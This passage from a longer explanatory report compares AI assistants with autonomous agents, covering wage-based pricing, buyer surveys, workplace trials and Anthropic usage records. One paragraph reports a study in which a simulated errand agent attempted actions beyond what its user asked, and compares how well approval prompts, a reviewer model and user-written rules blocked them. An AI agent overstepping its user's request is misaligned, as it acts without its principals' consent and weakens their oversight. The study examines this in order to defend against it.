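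That division of work undermines the 96 percent claim. For the $80,000 sales representative in Bain's example, a 96 percent saving would mean Ava costs $3,200 a year. If calls take up half of the representative's time, the employer still has to pay $40,000 for that time, so it would spend $43,200 in total and save 46 percent.

Every customer whose deployment Carmichael-Jack has watched had more people in sales and marketing a year later, according to the chief executive's essay. The essay gives no before-and-after figures, and growing companies may be more likely to buy sales software. Carmichael-Jack also predicts that one representative working with Ava will outperform most companies' entire teams. If that is right, a customer with a fixed sales target would need far fewer representatives. Carmichael-Jack argues that companies should get five times the output from their existing team instead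 of the same output from a fifth of it. But that depends on whether the customer can sell five times as much, which Artisan doesn't control.

### Prices set against wages

In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was planning to sell agents at prices comparable to salaries. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees up to $20,000*, an agent for "high-income knowledge workers" would cost $2,000 a month, one for software developers $10,000 and a "Ph.D.-level" research agent $20,000. The report drew on information OpenAI had shared with investors, so these were not list prices.

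The Decoder describes the agents as direct replacements for highly paid specialists. In *OpenAI mulls $20,000 monthly agent for PhD level research*, Srikrishnan Ganesan, who runs the software company Rocketlane, instead suggests that the agent could help a scientist who costs $500,000 a year do two or even five times as much.

The price fits both views. At $240,000 a year, the agent covers its cost if it adds 48 percent of what that scientist produces. A laboratory could use the extra output to do more research with the same staff, or the same research with fewer scientists. The break-even point is the same in both cases, though a salary-like price makes the second easier to imagine.

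Some investors want sellers to compete for employers' payroll budgets. Activant's *The Digital Payroll* (2026) contrasts a $900 billion market for business software with the $50 trillion that employers spend on knowledge workers. It describes vendors moving from charging $1,200 a year per seat to charging $10,000 per automated workflow. Activant is an investment firm that has backed a billing company in this field, so its essay is better evidence of what investors hope for than of what customers pay.

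Manny Medina runs Paid, whose software tracks what agents achieve and whose customers include Artisan. He argues that a vendor can't charge against a labor budget without proving that it "replaced the labor". This suggests that a vendor that sells this way has a reason to look for jobs the customer no longer needs and to put them in its reports.

Activant's figures suggest that most buyers don't yet pay this way. It cites a Jefferies survey in which 57 percent of IT leaders funded AI by moving money from existing budgets, and concludes that customers are taking it from other software. It also expects wage comparisons to become less persuasive when agents do things no person could, such as 400 fraud checks in 50 milliseconds, or when a company has never had a human team to compare them with. The comparisons could even hurt sellers. Activant cites a Gartner projection that an AI resolution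 could cost more than $3 by 2030, more than it would cost with many offshore employees.

### How a pitch could reach the payroll

Suppose the team leader at the imaginary support firm buys a copilot from the software budget. The leader will probably judge it by whether staff save time and like using it, and can call it a success without cutting any jobs. If the finance director instead buys the agent from the payroll budget, its $29,700 monthly fee has to come out of salaries. With salaries at $4,000 a month, the firm must cut eight positions to pay for it. The agent might be able to do the work of many more people, but the firm has committed to eight cuts before learning how well it works.

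The buyer's role in a company could matter because people within a company often want different things from AI. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT leaders responsible for business applications, and only 14 percent strongly agreed that IT, business users and senior management were aligned on which problems AI should solve. In a later survey of chief executives, Gartner (2026) found that 80 percent expected AI to force a medium or high degree of change in what their companies can do. Its analyst Don Scheibenreif said chief executives see "autonomous business", in which software agents make decisions and act, as an immediate goal. A seller who wants to replace whole processes may therefore find the chief executive more receptive than the IT department.

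Buyers are also changing how they judge AI. In a survey of 830 IT decision-makers, Futurum (2026) found that the share naming direct financial impact as their main measure of AI's return had nearly doubled, to 21.7 percent, while the share naming productivity had fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Financial impact includes higher sales as well as lower costs, so buyers who chose it don't necessarily want to cut staff.

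### What buyers say they want

*Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Agentic AI Era*, a BCG article (Dharani, Pineda and colleagues, 2025), reports that 91 percent of IT buyers wanted only partially autonomous agents. It does not give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the question.

Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that buyers want to keep their staff. An agent that resolves half of a support firm's cases and hands the rest to staff is only partially autonomous, but the firm might need far fewer people. Dharani and colleagues also report that customers see more value in agents that finish a job than in those that handle one step.

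The IT leaders Gartner surveyed were similarly cautious. Only 15 percent were considering, testing or using fully autonomous agents, although 75 percent were testing or using agents of some kind. Gartner attributes this to doubts about security, governance and reliability. 74 percent thought agents gave attackers a new way into their organization, and just 19 percent had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against false statements by AI. About 7 percent strongly agreed that agents would replace workers within two to four years, and another 29 percent somewhat agreed.

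Some of this caution should fade as agents improve. G2's *AI Agents* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 1,000 software buyers, found that buyers increasingly trusted agents to work alone, though only on low-risk tasks. These surveys all date from August 2025 or earlier, and agents have become much more capable since then.

Companies that have started automating report results closer to the pitch that AI can replace workers. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at large companies that were testing or using AI agents or other automation, and about 80 percent reported workforce reductions. Reductions were nearly as common at companies with poor returns as at those with high returns. Some companies may have cut staff because they expected savings that never came, and sales promises could have contributed to that expectation. They may also have had other reasons, and Gartner left out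 companies that had not begun to automate.

### What workers want automated

Employees seldom choose the software, but *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, compared what they want with what start-ups sell. It surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job to automation, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task completely. At least two AI experts rated how well current systems could do each task.

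The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the tasks. Tax preparers strongly wanted AI to schedule their appointments (5.0), while editors wanted to keep writing articles themselves (1.6). The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

Shao and colleagues used the descriptions of 5,156 companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to see what start-ups were building. They used a language model to pick out 1,723 AI companies and match them to the tasks. Of these matches, 41 percent involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate, which the researchers call a critical mismatch.

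That claim is too strong, because unwanted tasks made up about 44 percent of the tasks in the study. Start-ups chose them slightly less often than they would have by chance, so they seem indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them. The ratings are also noisy, since each task had about eight on average and differences between tasks explained only around 5 percent of the variation.

The matching can't show which start-ups sell replacements for workers, either. The language model classified products by whether their intended users were people who do a task, not by whether the product would do the task for them. A start-up selling editors a better spelling checker could match the same task as one selling publishers an automatic writer.

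### Benchmarks as sales material

A seller that prices its product against a wage needs to show that the product can do a professional's work. Some benchmarks provide direct evidence of this. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a person's without knowing which is which. A high score is evidence of capability, but it doesn't measure what share of a salary the product will save.

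Suppose a report takes an analyst seven hours, and a model's version is good enough half the time. If the analyst spends an hour checking each version and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, the average report takes 4.5 hours of human work, which saves the employer 36 percent of the labor. If the analyst could repair a bad version in two hours instead, the saving would be 71 percent, with the same benchmark score.

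Such a benchmark also tests the model alone, so it doesn't measure how well the analyst would do with the model as an assistant. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and agents together outperformed fully autonomous agents on certain tasks, and some researchers want benchmarks that score such teams. Without a benchmark of that kind, a vendor selling an assistant has no equally simple number to put in its pitch.

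### Testing the effect of a pitch

None of these surveys and studies links the wording of a pitch to a buyer's later staffing. Comparing Artisan's customers from before and after August 2026 could mislead, because the old slogan may have attracted companies that already wanted smaller teams.

In a better test, researchers would offer the same product at the same price to similar companies, choosing at random whether to pitch it to each company as an assistant or as a worker. They would record each company's hiring plans beforehand, then track its payroll, output and use of contractors for at least a year. They would also need to track the companies that didn't buy, because the pitch may affect who buys as well as what buyers do.

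That would take a very large study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly this many companies:

16 × (typical variation in headcount growth ÷ difference to detect)²

Suppose annual headcount growth typically varies by 15 percentage points between companies, and the worker pitch lowers it by 5 points among buyers. If only one company in ten buys, the average difference across everyone who heard the pitch is half a point, and detecting it would take 14,400 companies in each group. A vendor could instead vary only the training materials and success reports it sends customers after they sign. Because every company in that experiment would be a buyer, each group would need only 144. The smaller experiment could show whether telling customers they have hired a worker leads them to employ fewer people, but not whether the pitch changes who buys.

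## Experiments that compare AI assistants with AI agents

A trial of sales pitches would need thousands of companies, because few companies that hear a pitch buy the product. Trials of the products themselves are easier to run. Researchers can randomly assign workers to use an AI assistant or an agent, so differences in results aren't due to which workers would have chosen each tool. But many trials compare one product with no AI, and the two below that compare an assistant directly with an agent involve fewer than 60 people each.

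### From writing code to checking it

For *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students in spring 2025 to solve programming problems with GitHub Copilot and with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Every student used each tool for 40 minutes, in random order. They all already used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent. Some had to fix a bug in an existing program, some had to add a feature, and others had to collect data from the web and analyze it.

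Suppose a student has to add a feature to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The work has five steps, and the split between the student and the AI depends on the tool.

| Step | With Copilot | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the task | The student pastes the instructions into a chat and may have to add detail | The student pastes the instructions, and the agent looks through the project's files for the rest |
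| Preparing the computer to run the program | The student installs the right versions of the software | The agent does it |
| Writing the code | Copilot drafts it, and the student may have to create new files | The agent writes it and creates the files |
| Testing | The student runs the program | The agent runs it, often because the student asks |
| Fixing errors | The student asks for a correction, then tests again | The agent fixes many errors itself, and the student checks what changed and says what is still wrong |

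Copilot already wrote most of the code, so the agent mainly took over the steps before and after that. One student using Copilot spent about eight minutes setting up a computer to run the program, while students using the agent rarely had to mention this step to it.

That left students to check the result, which some found hard. One had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. Just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although with so few people this could be chance.

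Students solved 25 percent of the problems with Copilot (about 5 of the 20) and 60 percent with the agent (about 12). Successful attempts took an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. These times are hard to compare because there were so few successes and the problems solved with each tool were partly different. No student solved either data problem with Copilot.

The 12.5 minutes also exclude the time the agent spent working. With that time included, a solution took 27.9 minutes, so the agent didn't finish the job any sooner. The agent freed about 15 minutes of the student's time, but one student described "just kind of sitting there". An employer would benefit only if programmers had something else to do while they waited, such as supervising a second agent.

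Chen and colleagues chose problems that agents could not yet solve alone. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer agents would probably need less checking. The students tended to prefer Copilot for future work, even though they solved fewer problems with it.

### How much time each design saves

The best-known study of an assistant at work is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer support workers as their employer introduced, in stages, a tool that suggested replies. This let the economists compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. Workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average.

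The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba has tested both an assistant and an agent on support workers for Taobao, its online marketplace. In early 2024, it randomly gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results in *Generative AI in Action*.

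That August, Alibaba tested an agent that messaged customers directly. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised it on standard problems and handled their other chats as usual, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that trial.

| | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes to the customer | The worker | The agent, unless the worker takes over |
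| How much work the AI touched | Workers used a suggestion in about 22% of chats | About 6% of chats were standard enough for the agent |
| Average length of a chat | −1% | −3% for all chats, −15% for standard problems |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | No clear change for all chats, −0.41 for standard problems |
| Customers returning with the same problem | No clear change | No clear change |

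Each column compares workers who had the AI with workers who didn't. Workers were not randomly assigned to the assistant or the agent, and those in the assistant trial were all fairly new, so the table is only a rough comparison of the two designs.

The agent handled 11,069 chats and finished 35 percent of them alone. These chats were about 48 percent shorter than similar ones that a worker handled. (Wang and colleagues give 64.6 percent because they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) A worker had to take over the other 65 percent, which lasted 10 to 50 percent longer than if a worker had handled them from the start. All the time saved on standard problems therefore came from chats that the agent finished alone.

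Alibaba kept its system for assigning chats unchanged, though it could have used the saving to give each worker more of them. Workers with the agent had about as many chats open at once as before. They left their other customers waiting less often, and those customers rated them 0.09 points higher. Alibaba also paid workers for each standard chat whether or not the agent handled it, so they lost no income when it did.

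An assistant saves time only if the worker decides to use it, and many don't. In the Taobao trial, 18 percent of workers with the assistant never used a suggestion. Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to half of 7,137 office workers for six months (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which appears to describe an earlier stage of the same experiment, reports that on average only 38 percent of workers with a license used it each week.

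At Copilot's original price of $30 a month, a firm with 100 licenses and that level of use would pay $3,000 a month, or about $79 for each person who used it in a typical week. Most of the firms left their highest-priority workers out of the trial, so ordinary customers may get more use from their licenses. Workers' enthusiasm matters less for an agent that receives customers automatically. At Taobao, for example, Alibaba's software decided which chats went to the agent.

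### Who makes the decisions

Workers using the Taobao assistant decided what to say in every message, while those working with the agent mainly decided when to step in, and even that was often automated. Monitoring software handed 53 percent of the agent's chats over to workers, either because the problem was too hard for the agent or because the customer seemed upset. Workers chose to take over another 12 percent.

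When the software handed over a chat because the customer was upset, the customer's rating was 0.93 points lower than in similar chats that a person handled throughout. Workers sent fewer messages in these chats and did less to find a solution. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, the rating was only 0.52 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to timing, since workers usually stepped in before the point at which the software would hand a chat over. But workers may also have picked chats that were easier to resolve.

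*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the same shift toward supervision. The researchers randomly paired 2,234 people with another person or an AI agent and gave them 40 minutes to produce advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but it could not submit an advertisement. Although the researchers didn't tell participants until afterward whether their partner was a person, those working with the agent made 73 percent fewer text edits themselves than those paired with a person, and sent 56 percent more messages, especially suggestions and instructions.

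Giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee much of a check. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, randomly assigned 113 people to one of three ways of controlling an agent doing everyday tasks such as shopping and email. Some people approved each action, some relied on a second model to review it, and others wrote standing rules, such as to ask before spending money or never to delete anything. In a simulated day, the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

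People with standing rules faced about 11 approval requests, compared with 18 for people who approved actions one at a time, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, and they often gave it. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under these rules, a person had approved 133.

These were simulated errands, not paid work, and employees may be more careful when their jobs depend on it. Still, a setting like the default in HubSpot's Breeze, which requires approval for each action, could keep an employee involved without adding much judgment. An employer that noticed its staff approving nearly everything might decide it no longer needed to pay for the approval.

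### What people learn

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand work that an agent has done for them. The study randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two tools for building a small web game. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

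Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average chatbot user outscored nearly four in five agent users.

The students then had to add new features without the agent. Those who had used it started with better code but understood it less. These effects largely offset each other, so the two groups did about equally well. An employer who looked only at the finished game would have preferred the agent, and would have discovered the weaker understanding only when someone had to change the code without the agent's help.

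Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Those who kept giving instructions without reviewing the changes answered 62 percent correctly. The students who reviewed the changes knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

The chatbot in this trial was much more restricted than commercial assistants, which will write a whole program on request. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a chat assistant that could write full solutions. The study asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library that was new to them, and a randomly chosen half could use the assistant.

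The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library and was not significantly faster. What people asked the assistant to do seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write all the code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only to explain concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. The first four effectively used the assistant as an agent, which shows that a product's design only loosely controls how people use it.

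Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than assistants do, because people don't have to think through their questions. Balepur and colleagues found results that fit this prediction, but they measured how well students understood their own code rather than whether students learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

In customer support, by contrast, *Generative AI at Work* reports evidence that the assistant helped workers learn and improved their English. The type of work may explain the difference, because support workers answer similar questions all day and can learn good replies from the suggestions, while a programmer may be able to paste in a solution without reading it. The support workers also used their assistant for much longer than the programmers, who had only 35 minutes.

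### Whether less skilled workers catch up

Less skilled workers often gain the most from assistants. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they became faster and better at their work, while the most skilled workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Ni and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern at Taobao. They estimated that access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.81 points for workers whose ratings before the trial were in the bottom fifth, and lowered them by 0.28 points for those in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also returned with the same problem slightly more often. One possible reason is that the best workers began to spend longer in other chats, leaving each customer waiting.

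These figures may exaggerate how much the weaker workers caught up. People with unusually low ratings in one month tend to do better the next, just by chance. Yet the estimated gain for the bottom fifth is about as large as the entire rise in their ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, so almost none of that rise is counted as chance. Comparing them with equally low-rated workers who had no assistant should remove the chance improvement from the estimate, but the closeness of the two numbers suggests that some of it may remain.

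In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, the agent also narrowed the gap between students who knew more and less about web programming, but only in the quality of the games they built. Students who knew more built better games with the chatbot, while previous knowledge made no clear difference to the games built with the agent. It still strongly predicted how well students with the agent understood the code.

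Both designs can therefore let an employer get acceptable work from less experienced people, as with the aircraft technicians that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe. There is some evidence that less experienced customer support workers also learned to do the job better when they used the assistants. Less experienced workers who used the coding agent produced better work without learning to do the job better themselves, so their employer would depend more on the agent continuing to function.

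### Why the trials can't measure employment

Some of these results are easy to convert into a number of workers if the amount of work stays fixed. A 15 percent increase in issues resolved per hour, the same gain the imaginary support firm got from its copilot, lets 87 people do the work of 100.

Ju and Aral found that people with an AI partner produced 50 percent more advertisements each than people with a human partner. If each member of a human pair makes four advertisements, the pair makes eight, while a person with an AI partner makes six. An agency that replaced one member of every pair with AI would halve its staff and lose a quarter of its output. If it gave everyone who stayed an AI partner, it could cut a third of its staff and keep its output the same. If its clients wanted 50 percent more advertisements, it could keep everyone. Nobody in the trial worked alone, so we can't tell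 from it how much the AI partner added to what one person could do.

The Taobao agent would have saved far less labor. It was suitable for about 6 percent of chats and finished 35 percent of those alone, so it could have handled about 2 percent of all chats alone. That is the work of at most two people in a team of 100, and probably less, because the standard problems it handled take less effort. In 2024, a good assistant could apparently save more labor than this agent. Agents probably save more now, because Fin, an agent that Salesforce now owns, has an average resolution rate of 76 percent by the company's own count.

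These calculations describe what an employer could do, but none of the trials included an employer's actual decision. Most of the coding work took place within an hour or two, Alibaba's trials lasted 17 days and four weeks, and Microsoft's lasted six months. Companies may wait for a contract to end or for people to leave before they reduce a team, so the trials may have been too short to show any reductions. Alibaba also gave each product to all its support workers the day after that product's trial ended, which left no group without it for a longer comparison.

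A longer trial of the same kind would still miss most job losses, because it compares workers within one company. Suppose a company gives an agent to 50 of its 100 support workers and finds it needs only 90. If it cuts five from each group, or stops hiring for both, the groups still look the same. Measuring the effect on staffing would require giving the product to some companies and withholding it from others. Microsoft's experiment had 66 firms, but each one included workers with and without Copilot.

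Of these studies, the 2023 version of the support study comes closest to measuring employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with the assistant were more likely to stay with the company. That may be good for the workers, but it is weak evidence of how many of them the employer needed, because a company that wants a team of 100 will hire fewer replacements if fewer people quit.

None of these trials varied the price metric either, meaning whether the buyer paid per seat, per use or per result. They randomized only which tool people had or how it asked for permission. HubSpot's switch to charging per resolution doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, because it came with a large discount. A trial could offer the same agent to similar companies and randomly charge some a flat monthly fee and others a fee per resolution, set so that the expected bills are equal. Any later difference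 in staffing would then come from how the companies paid, not how much they expected to pay.

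## Usage records from the same models in different products

The trials that directly compared an assistant with an agent involved a few dozen students, while the companies that sell AI have records of millions of real sessions. Anthropic's records are especially useful because it sells the same Claude models in several forms. People use the Claude.ai chat app for free or for a flat subscription, and businesses use the API and pay by the token. Anthropic also sells two agents, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for other office work.

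If people hand over more of a task in Claude Code than in the chat app when both use the same model, the product's design may be the reason. But these people chose their product, unlike those in the trials, so the difference could also come from differences between the two groups of users.

### How Anthropic classifies a conversation

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations into automated and augmented use. Claude assigns each sampled conversation to one of five patterns, and the researchers see only the totals. The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* groups the patterns as follows. The examples are illustrative.

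| Pattern | What happens | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automated use | "Translate this document" |
| Feedback loop | The user hands over a task and reports back as needed | Automated use | Pasting in error messages until a program runs |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmented use | Reworking a speech paragraph by paragraph |
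| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmented use | Asking how a tax rule works |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on finished work | Augmented use | Asking for comments on a draft |

The two categories are hard to tell apart. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which counts as automated use, is a request to edit an email followed by "make it more casual". A user who asked for three or four such changes could equally be iterating on the task, which counts as augmented use.

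The share of use labeled as automated also depends on which model classifies the conversations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of Claude to classify app conversations from August 2025. The older version labeled 45 percent of them as automated use, and the newer one labeled 49 percent.

### The chat app and the API

In August 2025, Appel and colleagues found automated use in 77 percent of API records and augmented use in 12 percent. In the app, the shares were 49 percent automated and 47 percent augmented.

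Businesses use the API more for coding and less for coursework than people use the app, but this difference can't explain most of the gap in automation. Automated use outweighed augmented use in 97 percent of the tasks observed in the API, compared with 47 percent in the app. The 97 percent may be a little high because the researchers counted a pattern as zero when it was too rare to report without risking someone's privacy, and in the API the rare patterns are mostly augmented ones.

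A bigger problem is that API records omit much of what people do. Suppose a support employee uses a copilot that a software vendor built on Claude. When the employee clicks a button to get a draft reply, the vendor's software sends Claude the customer's message with an instruction to answer it. This would probably count as automated use, even if the employee then rewrites half of the draft. Anthropic also sees each API request separately, so it can miss collaboration that takes several requests. The 77 percent figure therefore describes how software passes work to Claude, and is weak evidence of how much work employees give up.

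The figure is also out of date. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes a sharp fall in the API's automated share by February. By then, Claude Code had become a large part of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks. The fall may therefore have more to do with which products were sending requests than with any change in how businesses used them.

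In the Claude app, augmented use rose to 52 percent by November 2025 and automated use fell to 45 percent. The January *Anthropic Economic Index report* suggests that new features may have encouraged collaboration. Claude could now create files, remember earlier conversations and follow "Skills", which customize how it carries out a workflow.

That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic had switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, and when it previously compared two classifiers, their results differed by as much as automated use fell here. Programmers were also moving their coding from the app to the API and Claude Code, which would leave fewer delegated coding tasks in the app. But automated use fell across many occupations, so this can't be the whole explanation. File creation could also have had the opposite effect, since a user who can download a finished spreadsheet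 has less reason to build one step by step.

### Automation and autonomy

In January, Anthropic added a second measure, autonomy, which is how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. It runs from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated because the user hands over the whole task, but it involves little autonomy because the original text largely determines the translation.

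API use was more automated than app use in November 2025, but app users gave Claude more autonomy on average. They also brought it longer tasks.

| November 2025 | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Automated use | 45% | About 75% |
| Directive conversations | 32% | 64% |
| Work-related use | 46% | 74% |
| Estimated time for a person to do the task alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Tasks that Claude judged successful | 67% | 49% |

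We can't tell from either measure how much paid labor the AI saves. A retailer that sends Claude 10,000 product descriptions to translate may no longer need a translator for them, even though the task gives Claude very little autonomy. Asking Claude to invent a bedtime story gives it a lot of autonomy but doesn't replace anyone's paid work.

### The same task in chat and in Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 report contains the most direct comparison of two product designs. It sorts sessions by their main output, such as a script, a blog post or a spreadsheet, and compares autonomy scores in Claude Code with those in chat and Cowork combined.

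Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, equivalent to 37 in every 100 sessions moving up one level. It scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output, and the gap for scripts and short pieces of code was 0.53 points.

People also ask the two products for different types of output, such as more explanations from chat, and these differences account for about a third of the gap. The remaining two thirds, roughly 0.25 points, come from people delegating more in one product than in the other even when they want the same type of output.

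The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt from a person.

A task with a single prompt can still involve a lot of human work. Claude Code can load files of background and instructions at the start of a session, so someone may have spent an hour describing the company's style before typing "write this week's post". The person may also rewrite the post afterward in another program. But hidden preparation probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 13 rounds and one.

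The true gap between a chat assistant and an agent may be larger than 0.37, because Anthropic counted Cowork, which is an agent, with chat. If Cowork users delegate about as much as Claude Code users, including them raises the chat average and narrows the measured gap.

### Product, model or user

People might delegate more to more capable models, and they use those models more often in Claude Code. Opus, then the more powerful of the two model families compared, was used in 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork. Anthropic therefore compared only sessions that used Sonnet, a cheaper family. Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, and Anthropic concluded that the product is "likely more important than the underlying model."

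That conclusion depends on what explains the remaining 0.26 points. The gap shrinks by 0.11 when the model family is the same, so we can roughly attribute that much to the model. If different outputs account for a third of the 0.26, as they did for the full gap, the product and its users together account for about 0.17. The product would then account for more than the model only if differences between users account for less than 0.06.

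Those differences could easily be that large. Some people might like to delegate and always score 4, while others like to stay involved and always score 3, whichever product they use. If delegators ran 60 percent of Claude Code sessions and 23 percent of chat sessions, the averages would be 3.6 and 3.23. That would produce the whole 0.37 gap even though the product had no effect on anyone. The gap would also remain when comparing the same tasks on the same model.

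People do seem to differ considerably in how they use AI. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a study in which 73 people managed a website's content through an ordinary interface, an AI assistant or both. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. The type of operation made no clear difference, even though some operations were riskier than others. According to the March *Anthropic Economic Index report*, chat app users who signed up at least six months earlier delegate less and iterate more than newer users.

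*Delegation and Oversight* (2026) describes a two-step choice in which a user first picks a product with a certain price, interface and limit on autonomy, then decides how much of that autonomy to use. Anthropic's records reflect both steps, so a high score for Claude Code could mean that the product encourages delegation or that people who already wanted to delegate picked it.

A fairer test would compare the same person's sessions in both products. Anthropic has suitable data because it linked about 9,700 survey respondents to up to 20 sessions each, across chat, Cowork and Claude Code. The comparison would control for lasting differences between people, but not for differences in the tasks they do in each product. For example, a marketing manager might write the chief executive's speech in chat and use Claude Code for routine posts.

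The product probably has some effect of its own. A chat user may have to paste in files and report errors that Claude Code can find for itself, which creates more rounds of conversation. In the trial by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, the agent took over similar steps even though the students had not chosen their tool. The size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown, and Anthropic's ranking of product above model is plausible but unproven.

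The developer also has some influence over which model people use. In February 2026, Sonnet was the default for paying users of the chat app, who had to switch to use Opus. Some of the apparent effect of the model may therefore come from the developer's choice of default, which is another product decision.

### What people still decide in Claude Code

After giving a single prompt, a person can have little left to do or can still make most of the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to itself. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

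Suppose an accountant wants a program that matches payments to invoices. The accountant decides which payments count as a match and what to do with partial ones, while Claude picks the programming language, writes the code and runs it. A typical session takes about four prompts, and Claude responds to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. Claude took about 5 actions and wrote 600 words after a typical novice's prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words after an expert's. Sessions with experts were also about twice as likely to end in success that Anthropic could verify, such as software passing its tests. So in Claude Code, heavier delegation often goes with more human expertise, which an employer would still have to pay for.

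The link between expertise and success may come partly from how they were measured, though. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for other reasons could make the user look more expert.

In chat and Cowork, too, people don't necessarily do less when Claude does more. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations whose workers usually do such tasks. In the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 34 percent more per turn than in the worst-paid third, and users also took 53 percent more turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement. That may be true for the person using Claude, but if each worker does more, employers could still need fewer workers.

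### What token costs explain

The API and the chat app differ in pricing as well as design. A subscriber who has not reached the plan's usage limit pays nothing extra for another round of changes to a blog post, while an API customer pays for the tokens in every round. Token pricing could discourage collaboration if customers respond to it.

Appel and colleagues found that businesses' use of Claude through the API responded only weakly to cost. Some tasks cost more because they take more tokens, and businesses used Claude more for these tasks than for cheaper ones. For example, coding and mathematical tasks dominated usage, even though they cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks. Across broad occupational groups, a 1 percent higher task cost was associated with 3 percent more use.

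Businesses use Claude for coding despite the high cost, since Claude is good at it and the work is valuable. But among tasks in the same occupational group that people approached in similar ways in the app, the researchers found that a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use. They call this result preliminary.

At that rate, a task that cost half as much would get about 22 percent more use. If the lower cost came from a price cut, the seller would collect about 39 percent less money from the task. Price cuts would thus be an expensive way for a seller to steer businesses toward particular tasks. This result is consistent with the example of the imaginary support firm, where the $0.99 fee was small compared with the $6.83 cost of a human resolution.

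The estimate is limited as evidence about pricing because it compares tasks that need different numbers of tokens, and Anthropic did not change any prices to see what customers would do. Tasks that were too expensive to automate would not appear in the records. Everyone in the sample also paid by the token, so the estimate can't show what would happen if Anthropic charged by the seat or by the result.

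Token use may matter more to the seller than to the buyer. In work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth of the median. One app therefore uses at least 15 times as many tokens as one explanation. Types of output that involve more autonomy tend to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68 in chat and Cowork.

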